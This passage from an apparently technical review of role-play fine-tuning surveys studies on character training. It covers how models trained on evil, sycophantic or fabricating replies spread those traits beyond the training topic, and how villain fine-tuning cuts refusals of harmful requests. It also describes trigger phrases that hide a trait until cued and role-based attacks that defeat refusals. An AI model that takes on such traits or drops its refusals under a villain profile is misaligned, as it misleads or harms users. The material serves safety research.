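A model can also do worse at a task because it is in character, even if nobody has changed its parameters. Let *G*(θ, *P*) be the score on some general test of a model with parameters θ and profile *P*, with ∅ for no profile. If θ<sub>0</sub> is the starting model and θ<sub>1</sub> the trained one, the difference between an ordinary assistant and a trained model in character splits into two parts:

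$$G(\theta_0, \varnothing) - G(\theta_1, P) = \underbrace{G(\theta_0, \varnothing) - G(\theta_1, \varnothing)}_{\text{cost of training}} + \underbrace{G(\theta_1, \varnothing) - G(\theta_1, P)}_{\text{cost of the role}}$$

A developer can remove the character profile before giving the model other work, which avoids the loss of general ability caused by playing the role but not the loss caused by training, because training changes the model's parameters.

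In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured how much playing a role reduced general ability in seven models without any character training. The models played eight characters from RoleBench, including Gaston, HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and then added questions from standard tests, so they could track how performance changed over time without generating a new conversation for every question.

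The models generally followed instructions less well in character than without a profile, both on everyday tasks and on IFBench, which sets exact requirements such as using four different coordinating conjunctions. The gap was smaller for larger models, but it was significant even for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some of that gap may come from the model staying in character, as with the ancient Roman who can't write Python. Similarly, a reply with four conjunctions would follow the instruction but break Hob's style.

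As the conversations went on, the characters' knowledge, style and personality moved away from the profile and towards the model's usual manner, especially when the user made ordinary requests. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's replies from the plain assistant's had fallen by 41%. The profile was still in the models' input, because the conversations fitted easily within their context windows.

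In the interviews, answers to everyday tasks improved as the character faded, until they were about as good as the plain assistant's. The models hadn't become better at staying in character while doing the tasks. With ordinary requests, answers improved at first but later got worse, with or without a character, so long conversations can make answers worse on their own. A single-question test will therefore tend to overestimate how well a model stays in character. At least in conversations about the character, it will also tend to overestimate how much the role interferes with other tasks.

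Neither this study nor KuaiRP measured all four combinations of training and profile, so it is unclear whether character training increases or reduces the loss of general ability from playing a role. Training a model on Hob's manner might make it easier for the model to stay in character, or harder for it to drop the character when the player wants a straight answer.

### Less acting, better service

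Game characters need to talk convincingly and call functions. In the Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue Challenge 2025, organised by Sony, entrants built fantasy-game merchants and guild receptionists that had to do both. The functions handled tasks such as checking the price of a sword.

In *Deflanderization for Game Dialogue*, Buakhaw, Kerdthaisong and colleagues (2025) noticed that GPT-4o-mini overacted, giving elaborate fantasy-style speeches when the player only wanted a price. They named their remedy after Ned Flanders, a rounded character in *The Simpsons* whom the show gradually reduced to his religion. In their prompt, they tell the model to keep its replies brief and realistic and to play the character "without over-acting".

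| Version | Function calls | Dialogue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.422 | 0.598 | 0.510 |
| Less acting | 0.436 | 0.614 | 0.525 |
| Less acting, two sample dialogues, no description of the world | 0.429 | 0.619 | 0.524 |
| Best entry | 0.587 | 0.615 | 0.601 |

Buakhaw and colleagues say the results support the idea that heavy role-play interferes with function calls. But the prompt alone raised that score by only 0.014. Their system also chose the functions in one step and wrote the character's reply in another, so a change in the role-play had little chance to affect which functions it chose. The best entry combined the same prompt with two turns of sample dialogue and no description of the world. A very similar version scored only 0.524, so it isn't clear what produced the improvement.

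*Talk Less, Call Right* (2025), which describes another entry in the same challenge, also reports that characters talk too long and misuse their tools. Stricter prompts with firm rules for function calls raised the entry's overall score from 0.519 to 0.571. Here too, the function-call rules may have helped more than the shorter replies.

In a separate track for models that entrants could train, Buakhaw and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on dialogue and function calls together. It scored 0.590 for function calls and 0.606 for dialogue. The same model with retrieval and rewriting instead of training scored 0.522 and 0.549. Character training therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at using tools if the corpus includes enough of the right calls. But the challenge tested the same kinds of function that the model had practised, so its general tool use could still have declined. Huang and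 Lian (2025) chose reinforcement learning over SFT in *Interactive AI NPCs Powered by LLMs* because the small training set made overfitting likely, and they took third place in the combined task.

The entry that came second overall avoided much of the problem by handling tool calls and conversation separately. In *Efficient Tool-Calling Multi-Expert NPC Agent for Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue*, Nuriyev (2025) first trained a single LoRA for both, and the conversation got worse. He then trained one LoRA to choose tools and another to turn their results into a reply. When the character only had to talk, the system switched both LoRAs off and used the original Qwen3, whose dialogue was already good.

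Nuriyev also gave the tool-choosing LoRA an imaginary function called "reply", which it selects when no real function is needed. This gives the model an alternative to making an unnecessary call, which KuaiRP did in 91% of such cases after SFT. All the versions share one copy of Qwen3-14B, and the system answered in about three seconds on average. The LoRA that worked tool results into replies tended to be too brief, so a merchant might give less detail about a sword than the player wanted.

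## Effects on values and safety outside the role

A studio that trains a model to play Hob Tarrant teaches it to lie to customs officers. His profile explains the lies, but training changes parameters that the model also uses when it has no profile. If the studio then uses the same model to answer players' questions about refunds, the model might mislead them too, or agree to requests it used to refuse.

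### An evil assistant with good exam results

The clearest evidence that a trained trait can spread comes from an experiment without fictional characters. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on replies that showed one of three traits: evil, sycophantic (flattering and agreeable) or hallucinating (confidently making things up). They collected ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance, and had GPT-5 write 6,000 replies per subject for each trait.

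A model judge scored how strongly the trained models' new replies showed the trait, from 0 to 100. With *p<sub>s</sub>* as the probability that the judge gives to score *s*, the result is a weighted average:

$$\text{trait score} = \frac{\sum_s s\,p_s}{\sum_s p_s}$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to 80, 0.2 to 60, and the remaining 0.2 to answers that aren't scores, the result is 75. A separate misalignment score counted only clear intent to harm or control people, or support for illegal or plainly unethical acts.

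Models trained to show evil, sycophancy or fabrication in one subject also showed that trait in others. Sycophancy and fabrication carried over strongly, and evil less so. Models trained to be evil still scored far higher for misalignment than models trained on merely wrong advice, which scored close to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, barely changed after the evil training but fell after the wrong advice.

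Su and colleagues conclude that the training changed the models' disposition but left their abilities largely intact. MMLU scores are weak evidence that abilities were preserved, because models in experiments by Shi and colleagues kept their scores even though they had stopped answering like assistants.

The experiment also differs from role-play in that its training records are plain questions and answers with no profile, so the assistant itself gives the evil replies. Hob's lies, by contrast, come with a profile that identifies Hob as the speaker.

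### Why a trait might spread

Su and colleagues treat character as a hidden variable that affects replies on every subject. A simple way to write this idea, for a question *x*, a reply *y* and possible characters *c*, is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose a starting model gives the helpful assistant a weight of 0.99 and a villain 0.01. If the villain would give a certain malicious reply about headaches with probability 0.2 and the assistant almost never would, the reply's overall probability is about 0.002. If training raises the villain's weight to 0.9, that probability rises to about 0.18. Training could raise the weight for health questions only, but a general increase would fit the data equally well and may be easier to learn. With a general increase, the model also gives malicious answers to questions about other topics, such as cars.

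Su and colleagues looked for such a variable inside the model using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations associated with particular traits. The evil data moved Qwen's activations further along the "evil" direction than the wrong advice did, and larger movements were associated with more evil replies. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, so the direction might accompany the behaviour without causing it.

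In earlier accounts, misalignment spreads because of content, as a model that learns harmful answers in one subject goes on to give them in others. The comparison with wrong advice was meant to test this, but the evil replies were both openly harmful and malicious in tone, so content and character changed together. A cleaner test would give the same harmful advice in a malicious voice and in a friendly one. The wrong advice also caused almost no misalignment, which is odd because the dataset came from earlier research on how narrow training causes broad misalignment.

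Another possibility is that the training damages the model's control over which persona it plays. Costa and Vicente's models, trained on insecure code, gave much less consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly in the same persona. That looks more like losing control than adopting one evil character. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals even when the data is harmless, which would make a model less safe without giving it a new character. More than one of these explanations could be true.

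### The assistant as one character among many

The hidden-variable account assumes that the helpful assistant is a kind of character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found good evidence for this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles and, in each role, answered 240 questions under five prompts. The researchers kept only the replies that fully or partially portrayed the role. They averaged the model's activations separately for the full and partial portrayals, so a role could have up to two vectors.

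The main direction in which these vectors differed was very similar in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were near one end, and bards and ghosts near the other. The default assistant was almost at the very edge, just 3% of the way in from the consultants' end. On the next nine directions it was somewhere in the middle. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the fully played roles:

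$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

Moving a model's activations away from the assistant end of the axis made it more likely to take on a role completely. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it. After the change, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Base models have had no assistant training, but moving their activations towards the assistant end still made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Assistant training therefore seems to build on characters the model has already learned from ordinary text.

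Lu and colleagues had models play a role for one turn and then asked a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant persona.

These experiments used prompts and direct changes to activations, so they don't show what character training does to the default persona. A developer could test this by measuring a model's position on the axis, with no profile given, before and after training on Hob's dialogue.

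Such a test should include several kinds of conversation, because a model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message. Requests for checklists or technical help kept it near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's inner life moved it away. A trained model might therefore handle refunds normally but behave less predictably with a distressed player.

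Lu and colleagues also used the axis as a safeguard. At several layers, they stopped the activation *h* from falling below a minimum value τ along the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If *v* has length 1, τ is 5 and the current value is 2, the formula adds 3*v*. If the value is already above 5, the formula adds nothing. This method cut harmful replies to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. In a role-playing service, it would probably make Hob sound like an assistant, so the developer might switch it on only when no character is active.

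### Ninety-five characters and their refusals

In *Beware of Your Po!*, researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on each of RoleBench's 95 English-language roles, then gave the copies 520 harmful requests. The original model refused 98.5% of the requests, while the fine-tuned copies refused 74.8% on average.

The loss of safety depended heavily on the character. Freddy Krueger, the killer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. Stephen Hawking refused 88.9% and Queen Catherine 94.0%. RoleBench's questions are mostly ordinary instructions, so a villain's manner seems to weaken refusals even when few of the training questions call for a refusal.

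The refusal rate may overstate the danger, because GPT-4o judged only whether each reply explicitly rejected the request. When asked about giving somebody a poisonous substance, the Gaston model generated a boast about Gaston's drinking. This was a bad answer and did not refuse the request, but it gave no practical help.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the models had a character prompt during the safety tests. Each model had learned just one character and may have played him regardless of the prompt. The results are therefore good evidence about single-character models, but weaker evidence about a shared model with no assigned role.

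The researchers' remedy, SaRFT (safety-aware role-play fine-tuning), looks for risky replies in the training data. It compares the starting model under two prompts. One describes the role, and the other adds instructions to be dishonest and answer everything. The method scores each reply under both prompts relative to the model without a prompt, but that reference cancels out. A reply *y* to a question *x* counts as risky if

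$$\pi_{\text{unsafe}}(y \mid x) > \pi_{\text{role}}(y \mid x)$$

This marked about 40% of the data for Freddy Krueger and Gaston, and 20% for Hawking. The model still trains on all the replies, but on the risky ones the loss also penalises it for moving away from the starting model's probabilities:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{risky}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

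The table shows refusal rates averaged over ten characters and three sets of harmful requests:

| Starting model | Before training | SFT, all parameters | SFT, LoRA | SaRFT, all parameters | SaRFT, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 73% | 83% | 87% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 81% | 83% | 92% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 91% | 86% | 95% | 97% |

LoRA alone isn't a dependable safeguard. Compared with full training, it preserved more refusals in Llama, about as many in Qwen and fewer in Gemma. SaRFT helped in every case, and with full training it scored close to ordinary SFT on role-play.

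Careful selection of the risky replies accounts for only part of the benefit. When the researchers applied the same penalty to randomly chosen replies, the fully trained Llama refused 83% of harmful requests, which achieved about 70% of the improvement from SFT to SaRFT. Most of the improvement came from keeping the model close to its original behaviour, as it did when Shi and colleagues had models rehearse their own earlier answers.

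### Refusals in the character's own voice

Character training made refusals more common in the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores out of 100 at three points in the process described earlier:

| Type of request | Original model | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 42.5 | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| Political | 82.0 | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| Sexual | 95.2 | 97.9 | 97.9 |

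On adversarial requests, the smaller 4B model improved even more after SFT, from 31.5 to 70.9. This is likely because some simulated players in the training data attacked the character's limits, and the replies presumably included many refusals and evasions. The developers credit the role-play data for the gain but didn't train a version without the attacks, so they haven't isolated the cause.

The adversarial score also measures something different from the refusal rate in *Beware of Your Po!*. In the adversarial test, a user tries to talk the model out of its role or its rules, and a reply passes if it keeps to the character's settings and to acceptable behaviour. A model that was better at playing its role would score higher even if its values were the same. Every test also included a character profile, so the results don't directly measure how the model behaves without one.

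### What decides the direction

Both projects used SFT, so the method alone can't explain why refusals fell in one and rose in the other. The replies in the training data explain the difference better. If Hob's corpus includes a player asking for something dangerous, and Hob answers "I'll not carry that, sir", the model learns that refusing is part of playing him. A model trained on a corpus where every request gets a cooperative answer learns that characters cooperate.

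Adding a few generic refusals may not be enough. One method in *Beware of Your Po!* mixed ordinary safety examples into the role-play data. With full training, this raised Llama's average refusal rate from 73% to 77% but lowered Gemma's from 91% to 88%. KuaiRP's training replies were in a character's voice, and its safety tests also gave the model a character to play, though they used single requests instead of whole conversations. Refusal examples probably work best when they resemble the situations in which the model will need to refuse.

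A model can also learn from the data when to show a trait. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 questions that began with a trigger, such as "persona: evil", and had malicious replies. The data also included the same questions without the trigger, paired with normal replies. The trained models showed the trait strongly with the trigger and hardly at all without it.

A character's profile could work in the same way. If the corpus pairs Hob's lies with his profile and also includes honest answers without a profile, the model could learn to lie only in the role. This is another reason to mix ordinary assistant data into a character corpus.

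However, confining a trait to a cue doesn't remove it. Su and colleagues' models still refused 92% to 97% of malicious requests without the trigger, but gave usable harmful answers in 44% to 95% of cases when given the trigger and a prompt written to suit the trait. A role-playing model could likewise pass every safety test when given no character profile, yet fail when a user supplies a villain's profile.

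### Villains who can't scheme

Safety training can also cause the opposite problem, making a model too decent to play immoral characters well. Jun and colleagues found this when they compared moral and immoral characters. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a larger scale with 800 characters from the CoSER corpus, 200 at each of four moral levels. None of the models had special training for the task.

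A model judge looked for places where the portrayal departed from the character's traits and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. With *D* as the sum of these deductions, *D<sub>m</sub>* as the largest and *T* as the number of turns, the score is

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

Two faults with severities of 2 and 1 in a four-turn dialogue give a score of 3.9. These are the averages for all models:

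| Moral level | Score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models had trouble playing selfish characters even when those characters had no wish to do harm. Turning on step-by-step reasoning didn't help. The models also tended to replace scheming with open aggression. In a scene between two manipulative rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match, while GLM-4.6, which had the highest villain score, wrote a tense battle of wits.

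Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and report that hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness drew the heaviest penalties among villains' common traits. Their figures for individual traits only partly support this explanation. Loyal characters received higher penalties than cruel ones at both levels where cruel characters appeared, although loyalty doesn't conflict with safety training.

The ranking of models is also weak evidence that safety training lowers villain scores. Yi and colleagues point to the low scores of the Claude models, which are known for strong safety training, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max scored even lower. Jun and colleagues compared one model before and after preference training, which gives better evidence that assistant training is at least partly responsible.

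### Choosing the role's values

Playing a selfish character well includes making selfish decisions. Lai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *RoleCDE*, wrote 23,871 dilemmas in which a character's own values conflict with conventional morality. A model plays the character, picks one of two options and explains its choice. A judge then sorts the decision by which side won and whether the model weighed the other side. The main score is the share of decisions that follow the role:

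$$\text{DBR} = \frac{RF + RC}{RF + RC + AC + AF}$$

*RF* counts decisions in favor of the role with no compromise in the reasoning, and *RC* counts those with a compromise. *AF* and *AC* are the corresponding counts for decisions in favor of conventional morality.

Among 17 models, the score ranged from 0.13 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.59 for GPT-4.1, and 12 models scored below 0.5. Making the dilemmas harder changed little. In tests of two smaller models, the models followed their role's values more often when playing family members and carers than when playing technical experts and officials.

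A low score doesn't always mean the model played the role badly, because GPT-4o wrote the role's values to oppose the moral ones. One character is a community leader who connects her neighbours and reports local problems, but her assigned value is to put personal gain above the community. A model that chooses harmony among the neighbours goes against that value but fits the rest of her description fairly well. The benchmark therefore probably overstates how often models abandon their characters.

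Lai and colleagues used SFT or DPO to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on replies that followed the role's values. The share of decisions that followed those values rose in all eight categories of role. Asking the models to reason first, without fine-tuning, had only a small and unstable effect. General ability changed little, with no drop of more than 3.4 points on four standard tests. Qwen's largest drop was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 65.6% to about 62.5%.

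None of those tests checks whether the models still refuse harmful requests, or whether they become more selfish without a role. Some of the training dilemmas reward putting profit above the law. The prompt always identifies whose values these are, which may keep them inside the role, but the experiment includes nothing like the normal replies that Su and colleagues used for prompts without a trigger. A studio that uses such data to make a smuggler more convincing should rerun the refund conversations before releasing the model.
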